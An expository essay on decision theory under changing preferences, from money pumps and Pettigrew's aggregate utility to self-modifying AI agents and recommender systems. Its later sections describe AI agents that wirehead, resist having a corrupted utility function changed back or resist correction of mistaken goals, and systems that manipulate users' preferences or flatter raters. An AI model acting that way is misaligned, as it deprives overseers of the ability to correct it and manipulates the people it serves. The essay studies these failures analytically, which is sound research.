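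A sophisticated agent can also do worse than a naive one. He and Zhou cite a 1999 result by O'Donoghue and Rabin about people who give extra weight to the present and choose when to take an immediate reward. Suppose a man owns a bottle of wine that would give him 4 points of pleasure in the first year, 7 in the second, 12 in the third and 20 in the fourth, when he has to drink it. He always counts future pleasure at half its value. If he is naive, he waits in the first year because 4 is less than half of 20. He waits again in the second year, then drinks the wine in the third, because 12 is more than 10.

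If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he will drink it in the third year, so in the second year he would compare 7 with half of 12 and drink it then. He foresees this too, so he now compares 4 with half of 7 and opens the bottle at once. His foresight loses him 8 points. The researchers He and Zhou conclude that it is hard, and perhaps not meaningful, to say which type is superior, because there is no common criterion for comparing them.

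Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated consumers with changing tastes choose the same plan and never revise it. An economist can then describe their behaviour with a single, unchanging utility function. But their tastes still change, so we can't use that function to decide which of their tastes to judge their outcomes by.

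### A prisoner's dilemma with a future self

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one where a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems well suited to them. A commenter on PlatypusNinja's post gave an example. Alice, whose utility function is A, chooses between u and v. Someone with utility function B is then born, and the two choose as a group between x and y, using the sum A + B. The example also works for one person whose utility function changes from A to A + B between the two choices.

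| | u | v | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| A + B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each evaluator cares about the results of both choices, including the one it doesn't make. Adding the scores for the two steps gives four possible outcomes:

| Choices | Total by A | Total by A + B |
|---|---|---|
| u, then x | 3 | 0 |
| u, then y | 1 | 1 |
| v, then x | 2 | 2 |
| v, then y | 0 | 3 |

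A naive chooser starts with u, hoping to follow it with x for a total of 3. But at the second step, A + B gives y a score of 1 and x a score of 0, so the chooser switches to y, and the total by the first evaluator is 1.

A sophisticated chooser predicts the switch. The second evaluator will choose y whatever happens at the first step, because the first step is over by then and adds the same amount to both options. The first evaluator is therefore choosing between u then y, worth 1, and v then y, worth 0, so it picks u. The naive and sophisticated choosers both end up with u then y. By either standard, this gives a total of 1, while v then x would have given 2.

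The commenter called this a prisoner's dilemma with your future self, and the numbers fit that description exactly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. Here, the first evaluator cooperates by choosing v, and the second cooperates by choosing x.

One apparent solution is for the first evaluator to bind the second. Another commenter imagined a robot that always does whatever most increases the utility of the people who exist at the time. Somebody asks the robot to commit to v and x, arguing that it will later be glad it did. The robot refuses because its later gladness doesn't benefit the people who exist now. Someone replied in the thread that the robot has miscalculated. Alice gets 2 from v and x and only 1 from what will happen otherwise, so the commitment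 is worth making for her sake alone.

That is correct if the only choice is between committing to v and x and not committing. But if Alice can commit the group to anything she likes, she will choose u and x, which gives her 3. The total by A + B is then 0, compared with 1 without any commitment. So the power to bind one's later self doesn't by itself produce the outcome that is better by both standards, because the first evaluator can choose whatever it likes best.

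Resoluteness doesn't produce v and x either if it only means sticking to the plan that looked best at the start, since that plan was u and x. McClennen's defence points to a more limited version, in which the later self follows a plan only if it does at least as well by its own standards as it would have without one. This rules out u and x, which gives the later self 0 instead of 1, and allows v and x, which gives it 2. The first evaluator could then choose v, confident that the later self would choose x.

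But its confidence has to be justified. Once v has happened, the second evaluator would get 3 from y and only 2 from x, and nothing it does can undo the first choice. It has to choose x because of the part it would have played in a bargain, even though it didn't exist when the bargain would have been made. A person might choose x out of a sense of fairness to her younger self. But if she feels that strongly enough to choose x, then x has a value to her that isn't in the table.

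### Paying to go round in a circle

Inconsistent preferences can also cost money. Suppose Bob values a pound at one point before and after his change of taste. On 13 June, a dealer sells him a stamp for 40p. The stamp is worth +1 and the money −0.4, so the trade scores +0.6. The next day Bob values the stamp at −1, and the dealer charges him another 40p to take it away. This trade also scores +0.6. Bob's logbook shows a gain of 1.2, but he has the same stamps as before and is 80p poorer.

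Bob's round trip was a mistake according to both his old and new utility functions. The old one assigns +1 to gaining the stamp and −1 to losing it, and the new one assigns −1 and +1. Under either function these values cancel, and Bob has lost 0.8. If his tastes alternated every day, 50 rounds would leave him £40 poorer, even though his logbook would show a total of 60 points.

A naive Bob falls for this, as he doesn't expect to want rid of the stamp. A sophisticated Bob who uses present-function evaluation sees on the 13th that buying the stamp will lead to a total of −0.8, so he keeps his money. But if he uses real-time evaluation, he buys the stamp even with perfect foresight, because he expects +0.6 from each trade. His plan is dynamically consistent and it still costs him 80p. So consistency alone doesn't protect him, and he can protect himself without having stable tastes. (If he enjoyed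 having the stamp overnight by more than 0.8, he would have got good value. He would in effect have rented it, and his mistake would be to score only the trades.)

Philosophers call an arrangement like the dealer's a money pump, and many of them take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) shows that an ordinary change of mind is enough to make you vulnerable. Suppose a friend offers you a ticket for this evening, either to *In the Heights* for free or to *Hamilton* for a small price. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay for that ticket. In the afternoon you change your mind and pay a little to swap. You end up at *In the Heights*, which you could have seen for free. The same thing can happen to anyone whose preference between two options switches, whatever the reason. The hyperbolic discounter, for example, would pay to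 exchange $100 in 30 days for $110 in 31, and a month later would pay to change back.

Pettigrew discusses an argument of this kind by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues against Parfit's suggestion that we may reasonably care less about our distant future selves because we are less closely connected to them. We will share fewer memories, beliefs and character traits with them. Ahmed points out that these connections don't fade at a steady rate. You will forget most of your current thoughts within an hour, but the person you will be in a year and an hour will have almost as much in common with you as the person you will be in a year and a minute. If your concern follows these connections, it will fall steeply at first and then level off, much as the hyperbolic discounter's does.

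Ahmed adds that a rational person should use the same discount function on every date, a condition called stationarity. He asks why Alice's concern for her future should depend on how long she has already lived. If her discount function is the same on every date, but its discount rate is higher for the near future than for the distant future, her preferences will reverse as time passes, and a trader can exploit her. He concludes that such discounting is irrational.

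Pettigrew denies that rationality requires stationarity. If 1 March was an ordinary day for Alice, she will have forgotten most of it by 2 March. If her first child was born on 1 September, she will remember that day vividly on 2 September. So she may be more closely connected to her next-day self on 1 September than on 1 March, and on Parfit's view she can discount differently on the two dates. But Pettigrew accepts that this isn't a complete answer, since somebody whose days are all much alike could satisfy stationarity and still be exploitable.

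His main reply is that being exploitable is not a fault in itself. He agrees that it is irrational to choose an option that is certain to leave you worse off than another. But having preferences that would lead you to such a choice, given the right pair of offers, is not the same as making it. You may have no reason to expect those offers, and no other set of preferences would serve you better in every possible situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have avoided paying for the two swaps. But if your friend had offered you a ticket in the morning with no chance to exchange it, you would have chosen *In the Heights*, which is the wrong choice according to the morning preferences you actually have.

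Pettigrew contrasts this with incoherent beliefs. Someone who is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet, will accept a pair of bets that together lose at least £5 however tall Andi is. There is also an argument against these beliefs that doesn't depend on meeting a clever bookmaker. Given a fixed value for money and a suitable way of averaging over all the bets the person might face, some coherent set of beliefs does better on average, whatever the world is like. A similar argument against changing preferences would need a fixed standard for how well each decision went. Changing preferences don't provide one, because the morning and afternoon preferences rank the tickets differently.

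This seems right as a defence of people whose tastes change. It matters to Pettigrew's own theory, in which people combine their past, present and future preferences with weights that can shift over time. But it doesn't excuse Bob if he knows that he will dislike stamps tomorrow and that the dealer will be waiting. Both of his utility functions assign doing nothing 0.8 more utility than the round trip, so they provide a common standard for that pair of trades. His mistake is buying the stamp, which he could have avoided by planning ahead, without changing his tastes. If the change of taste takes him by surprise, the loss is bad luck and no more evidence of irrationality than losing a fair bet.

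### Rule by the first period

To be dynamically consistent without predicting his future preferences, Bob would have to keep acting on the ones he started with. In Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the weights at every age must be proportional to d^1, the weights at the beginning. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and says it is, in a sense, "the very definition of dynamic consistency". Bob would then collect stamps for the rest of his life because that was the best plan by his first-day preferences, even though he would get no satisfaction from them after 14 June.

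In Pitis's view, a generation shouldn't have to carry out the wishes of its ancestors, which is a strong reason not to rely on dynamic consistency for long-term policy. The same applies to a single person. At twenty, you may have had firm views about how you should live at fifty, but at fifty you know more and have to live with the result.

The first-period dictator doesn't have to be selfish, however. If Bob uses real-time evaluation from the start, he is consistent and still stops collecting stamps when he stops liking them. Pitis makes a similar suggestion about generations. We could combine all their preferences into one ranking and think of the dictator as a benevolent third party who acts on it. Somebody would still have to choose the method of combining preferences, and that method would then apply permanently. A later generation that rejected it would be just as bound by it as by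 its ancestors' tastes.

With infinitely many generations, even a benevolent ranking favours the early ones. Suppose every generation's utility has a positive weight and the utilities have upper and lower limits. For the total to be finite, the weights must shrink towards zero fast enough that the combined weight of all generations after a given date can be made as small as you like by choosing a later date. So whenever the earlier generations clearly favour one policy, the generations after some date can't change the result, whatever they prefer. Pitis calls this a finite prefix dictatorship and considers it not much better than rule by the first period alone.

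He responds by giving up a little consistency. In the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent that plays for one day and works for the next thirty has already secured about 3.09 by the first day's standards, more than it would get from working forever. What it does after that hardly matters by those standards. So the agent could follow each plan for a fixed number of days and then make a new one. Or it could carry its old weights forward but mix in some of its current preferences every day, so that the first day's influence gradually fades.

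Pitis tests the gradual method on an agent whose preferences shift over the first ten days, until it wants to play once every ten days. If the agent sticks to its first plan, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 judged by its first-day preferences. If each day's weights are 90% inherited and 10% new, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105 by the same measure, only 3% less. If it ignores its past weights, it plays for the first five days and the value falls to 2.635.

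The loss is small because the first day's evaluator discounts the future heavily. A day's work 50 days away counts about half a percent as much as a day's work now. Someone who cares about the distant future as much as about tomorrow would lose far more by letting later preferences take over. The person choosing an immigration policy for twenty years ahead, who expects to drift into illiberal views, may well think the loss is too large to accept.

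## Choices that change the preferences used to judge them

So far, Bob has been able to plan around his change of taste, but he has done nothing to cause it. Some choices, however, change the chooser's preferences. These give Bob a second way to earn points, because besides getting more of what he wants, he can start wanting something that is easy to get.

Suppose Bob gives breathing no points at the moment, and a hypnotist offers to make him love it for a fee worth 5 points. Bob would then count +1 for every breath, or about 20,000 points a day, as much as he gets from 2,000 films.

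When Bob pays the fee, he gets nothing he values that day in return, so he writes −5 in his logbook. Afterwards he writes +1 for each breath. He would give the same scores if he judged each step separately and kept no total. When he uses the running total as a record, he therefore approves the same trades as he would under per-decision evaluation, because an entry is positive only when the step is an improvement by his preferences at the time.

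The two methods lead to different choices when Bob uses the sum as a goal. If he wants the largest possible total by the end of the year, he should visit the hypnotist at once, even though the visit itself counts as a loss under both methods. More generally, an agent that maximises its expected running sum has a reason to acquire preferences that are easy to satisfy, whether or not it now cares about satisfying them. Parfit's addict gained points in a similar way, but only because somebody else gave him the drug, whereas this agent would seek it out.

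### A novel that its author will come to dislike

Pettigrew describes a woman called Cheragh who has been thinking about writing a great novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, and the book will meet her present standards but not her new ones. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will know that the book would have met them.

Pettigrew gives no scores, but we can add some to illustrate the case:

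| | By her present standards | By her later standards |
|---|---|---|
| Write the novel | +8 | −2 |
| Don't write it | 0 | 0 |

Under present-function evaluation, writing the novel scores 8 and not writing it scores 0, so she should write it. Real-time evaluation uses the standards she will have when the book is finished. Under those, writing it scores −2 and not writing it scores 0, so she should not. She will regret either choice. If she writes the novel, she will prefer the 0 she could have had to the −2 she got. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had the 8. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-frustrating. Krister Bykvist gives a similar example of someone deciding whether to marry who knows that either choice will make them prefer the other.

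The real-time answer depends on when her standards rise. The calculation above assumes that they rise while she is writing. If they rise only after she finishes, her running sum gets +8 for the novel. The later fall from +8 to −2 is a revaluation, which the running sum leaves out. A stage sum would still count against the book, because she would spend the following years as the author of a novel she thinks is poor.

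Cheragh can't decide by avoiding regret, since both options lead to it. Pettigrew argues that she should ignore regret anyway, and consider how she will rate the outcome she gets from each option, not the one she misses. His example is a cafeteria with two set menus, each starting with a pill that changes your tastes. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream whichever menu you choose. But if you score sorbet 8 and ice cream 10 after the first pill, and −10 and −8 after the second, the first menu gives you 8 and the second −8, so the first is clearly the better choice.

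Expecting to be glad of a choice can mislead in the same way. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she had them rather than the other. "I'll be glad I did it" therefore supports both options equally. Pettigrew concludes that her strong present preference for a child without the risk breaks the tie, so she should wait.

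The cafeteria example is convincing, but the reasoning behind it also sends Bob to the hypnotist. In both cases the chooser asks how highly they will rate what they get. This seems harmless with desserts because most people just want to enjoy their dessert and don't mind which flavour they enjoy. Cheragh presumably wants more than to like her own book. If liking it were all that mattered, she could spend a year reading only bad novels, so that her standards fell and her own book rose from 8 to 15. Few novelists would think that this improved the book. (Pettigrew's own theory also gives some weight to her present preferences, which limits how much she can gain from such a plan.)

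If she expects her later standards to be more accurate, 8 is already too high a score for the novel, for the reason Parfit gave about the young man who expected to be wiser at forty. The two methods continue to conflict only if she thinks neither set of standards is better, or has no idea which is.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Some researchers have studied this conflict in artificial agents, whose goals could change if someone edited a few lines of memory. One starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch replaces the reward with a utility function and asks what happens if that function can change. She imagines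 a screen that shows the agent its current goal at each step, and describes three ways the agent could respond.

- Agent 1 pursues the goal on the screen now and acts as if it will stay there.
- Agent 2 predicts what the screen will show and maximises the sum of the utilities it will have at each step.
- Agent 3 judges everything, including the past, by the goal it will have at the end.

A commenter proposed another agent, known in the thread as Agent 4. Like Agent 1, it judges the future by its present goal, but it knows its later choices will follow its later goals. In the terms used earlier, Agents 1 and 4 both use present-function evaluation, but Agent 1 is naive and Agent 4 is sophisticated. Agent 2 uses real-time evaluation.

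A small game from the comments shows how the agents differ. The agent moves twice, sending A or B each time. By its original goal, AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. Between the moves, a program swaps the scores of AA and AB, which the agent could have predicted. Agent 1 sends A, aiming for AA, but then switches to B and gets AB, the worst result by its original goal. Agent 4 foresees the switch, so it starts with B and then chooses B again, which gives it 1. If the payoff arrives at the end, Agent 2 deliberately sends A and then B, because AB will be worth 10 by then.

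Heinisch tests her agents on the Simpleton's Gambit, a bargain that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring invented. The agent receives the maximum utility at every future step, and in return it becomes a "Simpleton" that always performs the same default action. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the agent has 11 steps left. If it refuses, it gets 0.6 at each step. If it accepts, it gets 0 for the present step, and everything scores 1 under its new goal. Under its original goal, the Simpleton's default action scores only 0.1 a step.

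| Agent | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assumes its goal will last | 6 | 6.6 |
| 2: uses the goal it will hold at each step | 10 | 6.6 |
| 3: uses its final goal | 11 | 6.6 |
| 4: uses its present goal and predicts its later choices | 1 | 6.6 |

Agent 2 accepts whenever the immediate loss is smaller than the total later gain. Here it loses 0.6 now and gains 0.4 at each later step, so two later steps are enough. Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 4 refuses by a wide margin, because it foresees that the Simpleton will do very little for Agent 4's present goal.

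Agent 1 also refuses, but for a bad reason. It assumes it will keep earning 0.6 a step whatever the screen shows, so it expects to lose only the step spent accepting. If accepting took no time, both options would score 6.6, and it would be indifferent to becoming a Simpleton. Heinisch makes a similar point in the comments.

Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it is dynamically inconsistent and Agent 3 because it would wirehead at every opportunity. She invited readers to find flaws in the remaining agent, Agent 2. A commenter replied that it would try to acquire "big, easy utility functions", as Bob would if he were maximising his logbook total. Heinisch agreed that Agent 2 would probably take the gambit if enough steps followed. She also thought it resembled people, who sometimes choose their goals for the happiness of achieving them, as self-help books recommend.

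Another commenter's argument that every such machine will end up wireheading doesn't hold for Agent 4. The commenter reasoned that, whatever its goal, a machine computes some measure and picks the behaviour that makes the measure highest, so it will eventually change the measure. But Agent 4 uses its current measure to score the future in which it has a different one, and that future scores 1 out of a possible 11.

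Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They compare three ways for an agent to value its future. A "hedonistic" agent uses its future utility functions, as Agent 2 does. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but overlooks how changing itself would alter its later choices, as Agent 1 does. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts its later choices, as Agent 4 does. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent is realistic.

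Their example of the hedonistic kind is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function so that it always equals 1. Once it has done this, it no longer has a reason to play chess, but it has a reason to stop anyone from changing the function back.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent judging by its present utility function won't change that function, provided that it modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues go further and prove that every optimal policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) for a realistic agent leaves its behaviour essentially unmodified. Their model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, which no real system could do, so the result also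 covers agents with less power to modify themselves.

"Harmless" here means that the agent keeps pursuing its original goal, which is only good if that goal was right. In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain ask how an AI system with utility function U_1 should score a plan that would change that function to U_2. If it uses U_1, it will resist any attempt to correct a mistake in its goal. If it uses U_2, it will wirehead. To avoid both, they suggest a third kind of goal, defined as whatever an idealised process of working out human values would eventually settle on. The agent's best guess about that goal could then change while the goal stayed the same. They admit that this would be unwieldy and that somebody would still have to specify the process.

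### When a system can influence the person it serves

The same problem arises when one agent acts for another. A system that tries to satisfy its user can either meet his existing preferences or change them to match what it provides. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll et al., 2024) analyses this problem formally and compares eight goals for such a system.

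The analysis starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores a move from s to s′ by action a. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps.

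A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects how they evaluate what the system does, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

so the system's action can affect the person as well as the world. The same move can now have as many scores as there are cognitive states. (Writing θ into the description of the state doesn't settle which score to use.)

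A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step. If no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose an objective. The paper writes this objective as U(ξ), a score for a whole trajectory ξ of states, cognitive states and actions.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, θ can include beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences, because existing methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them. The model therefore doesn't draw Strohmaier and Messerli's line between learning and fundamental preference change. Carroll and colleagues do think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function, and a designer could use a method that draws the line.

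Their main example is a system that can show a man conspiracy theories or do nothing. By his natural preferences, being shown them scores −100 and being left alone +10. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and by his new preferences being shown more scores +100 and being left alone −100. If the system stops, he goes back to his natural preferences. Over ten steps, the two simplest policies score as follows:

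| | By his natural preferences | By his altered preferences | Real-time sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

The real-time sum counts the −100 only once, because by the second step the man has changed and assigns +100. After two steps, the total is 0 for showing him the theories and 20 for doing nothing. After three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and influencing him has the higher total from then on.

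A larger penalty on the first step would only delay this. If the man's first exposure scored −1,000,000, influencing him would give a higher total after a little over 11,000 steps, because each later step earns 90 more than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions where the system can permanently move the person from one to the other. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, every policy that maximises the real-time sum over a long enough period will change the person.

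### Eight objectives and how they fail

An alternative is to score everything by the preferences the man had at the start. This works if he is in his natural state when the system first learns what he wants. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, it will convert him again, because it still scores outcomes by his old preferences. The paper calls this lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because he will say each time that he wants to stay as he is.

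Using a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that the system will leave them unchanged. In a case adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could push him into becoming one. He then hates the life and scores it at −10 a step, but a system that judges by his initial ambition will encourage him to continue forever. Derek is in much the same position as Cheragh, except that the assistant makes the choice for him.

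The full list of objectives is below. "Natural" preferences are the ones the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences held at each step | Often favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it favours influence even more |
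| Initial reward | By the preferences held at the start | Can lock them in, can still favour changing them, and can leave the person very unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | By the person's natural preferences at each step | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the preferences held at each step, with a ban on altering how they develop | Rules out good influence too, and often permits nothing but inaction |
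| Myopic reward | By the preferences held now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour influence that works at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could have | Often permits nothing but inaction |

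A myopic system can still manipulate people if the manipulation works quickly and the harm comes later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and lowers the reader's trust afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead counts only the click, while one that looks further ahead also counts the lost trust and may avoid the headline. But a long horizon makes slow manipulation worthwhile, so no horizon is safe in every case.

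ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, which means every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. In the conspiracy example, only inaction passes, because any exposure is worse than none by the man's natural preferences.

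Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a ninth objective could avoid all these failures. In their example, Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, a nudge scores −100 and being left alone +10. Once she is energised, a nudge scores +100 and being left alone −100. These are the same numbers as in the conspiracy example, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, and nobody would want the other system to convert the man. An objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

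A critic could reply that the model omits whatever makes the two cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false. The paper accepts that its argument depends partly on such omissions, but answers that in practice nobody will be able to collect all the relevant facts and include them in the scores. This seems right for a system that talks to millions of people about all kinds of subjects, but less so for an exercise app, whose designers can decide in advance which kinds of influence they want.

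Carroll and colleagues also match some of the objectives to methods then in use. Recommender systems trained to get clicks come close to maximising the real-time sum, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to maximising final reward, so an answer can score well by flattering the rater. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions. The examples are deliberately tiny, and they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

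### How unstable people's answers are

The 2024 analysis assumed that the system already knew each of the person's possible reward functions. In practice, it would have to work them out from people's answers, and people don't always give the same answer twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this by asking members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney.

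Each patient had eight listed features, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and their past drinking. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, over as long as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

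On average, these people departed from their most common answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when the choice was hard, with several features favouring each patient. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

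The 6% to 20% includes people who gave two different answers within one session, so it doesn't measure lasting changes of mind. To look for those, Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by whether their answers were stable and whether their fitted models were:

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 | 49 |
| Unstable answers | 55 | 153 |

People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. This could mean that they had worked out what they thought, or that they were tired and taking a shortcut. An AI system should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. The 153 people who were unstable in both respects kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. The choices alone don't show why these changes happened, and Keswani and colleagues conclude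 that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

AI models predicted the unstable participants less well. One type of neural network, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both respects than for the 147 who were stable in both. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on the whole group, the gap was 5 points. Some of the gap was inevitable, because no model can match a person who answers the same question both ways. But for the 153, errors also grew as more questions separated the prediction from the training data, clearly in three of four tests. Random slips alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so some of these people probably changed how they were deciding, at least for a while.

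The study covered only days or weeks, and the participants were lay people making imaginary decisions. It still shows a practical problem with real-time evaluation. A system that treats every new answer as a new preference can reverse a decision, then switch back, and count both changes as improvements, as Bob does with his stamps.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Two papers from 2026 take up the 2024 analysis. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that alignment methods still assume fixed preferences. For example, a personalised assistant optimises for its current estimate of what its user wants and does not account for changes in the user or in society.

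Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that designers should ask how a system may affect the way preferences develop, instead of looking for the right preferences to satisfy. They distinguish four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. The layers can conflict, and people form all of them partly through the tools they use. On this view, a well-designed system may change a person's preferences, but only without manipulation and within limits the person would endorse on reflection.

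This fills a gap that Carroll and colleagues pointed out in their own model. Their reward functions score what the system does, but cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another. People have preferences about such changes. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows he will if he spends time with his friend Gail. Judged only by how he values frivolity now, an evening with her seems a poor use of his time, but his wish to become more like her is a reason to go.

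The same kind of preference could distinguish the two cases with identical numbers. Diana may want to be someone who exercises, even while she resents the nudge, whereas the man in the other example presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran would use these higher-order preferences to limit what a system may do.

But higher-order preferences can change too. Once the man believes the theories, he may be glad that somebody showed them to him, and he may want to remain a person who sees through official lies. A designer could protect him by counting only the wishes he had before the system influenced him. But someone who grew up among conspiracy theorists may never have wanted to think differently, and under that rule the system could not help him do so.

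## Weighing past, present and future preferences together

The methods so far score each step or outcome by one set of preferences, either the agent's current set or a later one. Pettigrew thinks that someone whose values may change should use several sets at once. He had spent over a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change his values.

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. A self is the person at one time, with the values she has then. The present self makes decisions for the whole group. In a 2021 blog post, Pettigrew describes this power as temporary, since each self takes it over from the last and soon passes it on. He concludes that the present self owes the others some consideration, as a voter does to the other people a policy will affect.

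### The rule and Aneri's career

Pettigrew calls his rule the Aggregate Utility Solution. It scores each possible outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that the person's different selves give it, then favours the option with the highest expected score:

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × Σ_i α_{s,i} U_{s,i}(a, s).

Here a is an option and s is a scenario, a full account of how things might go, including how the person's values develop. P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to s, supposing she chooses a. U_{s,i}(a, s) is the score her self at time i in that scenario gives to the whole outcome, and α_{s,i} is that self's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1 in each scenario. If the present self has all the weight, the rule becomes present-function evaluation. The general rule differs from real-time evaluation because every self scores the whole outcome, including what happens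 before and after its own time.

His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than directing her own work. The conservation job offers some room for self-direction and police work offers very little, so by her present values the conservation job suits her better. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work would now.

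Suppose the conservation job scores 10 by her present values and would leave them unchanged. Police work scores 4 by her present values and 11 by the values it would give her. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight w, the two options score

- conservation: 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10
- police: 4w + 11(1 − w) = 11 − 7w

Police work scores higher than conservation only if w, the weight on her present values, is below 1/7. It is 6 points worse than conservation by her present values and 1 point better by her later ones, so her later values must get more than six times the weight of her present ones. With equal weights, police work scores 7.5 and conservation scores 10, so she should turn police work down.

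Pettigrew's own figures are more favourable to police work. He gives conservation a utility of 5, and he gives police work 3 by Aneri's present values and 10 by her later ones. Police work therefore wins if w, the weight on her present values, is below 5/7. He also supposes that with her later values she would rate conservation at only 1, but the calculation doesn't use that number because she will have those values only if she joins the police.

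So far we have assumed that Aneri knows her values will change. If there is a 20% chance that they won't, police work scores 0.8 × (11 − 7w) + 0.2 × 4, which is at most 9.6, so no choice of w makes it the better option.

### Why he combines utilities

Pettigrew rejects combining the selves' rankings of the options or their overall evaluations (the expected utility each self gives to each option), arguing that both methods lose information that matters.

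A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. In one of his examples, three voters score option A at 10, 4 and 7 and option B at 1, 5 and 3. Three other voters score A at 5, 1 and 6 and B at 4, 10 and 4. In each group, the first and third voters prefer A and the second prefers B, so any method that uses only rankings must give both groups the same result. But A has the higher average in the first group (7 to 3), and B has the higher average in the second (6 to 4).

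Another problem with rankings is that, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, no method of combining them can always meet three conditions: if every member of a group prefers one option to another, so does the group; no single member always decides; and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew would give up the third condition, because where members rank other options gives a rough indication of how strong their preferences are. But if we already know the strengths, he thinks we should use them directly.

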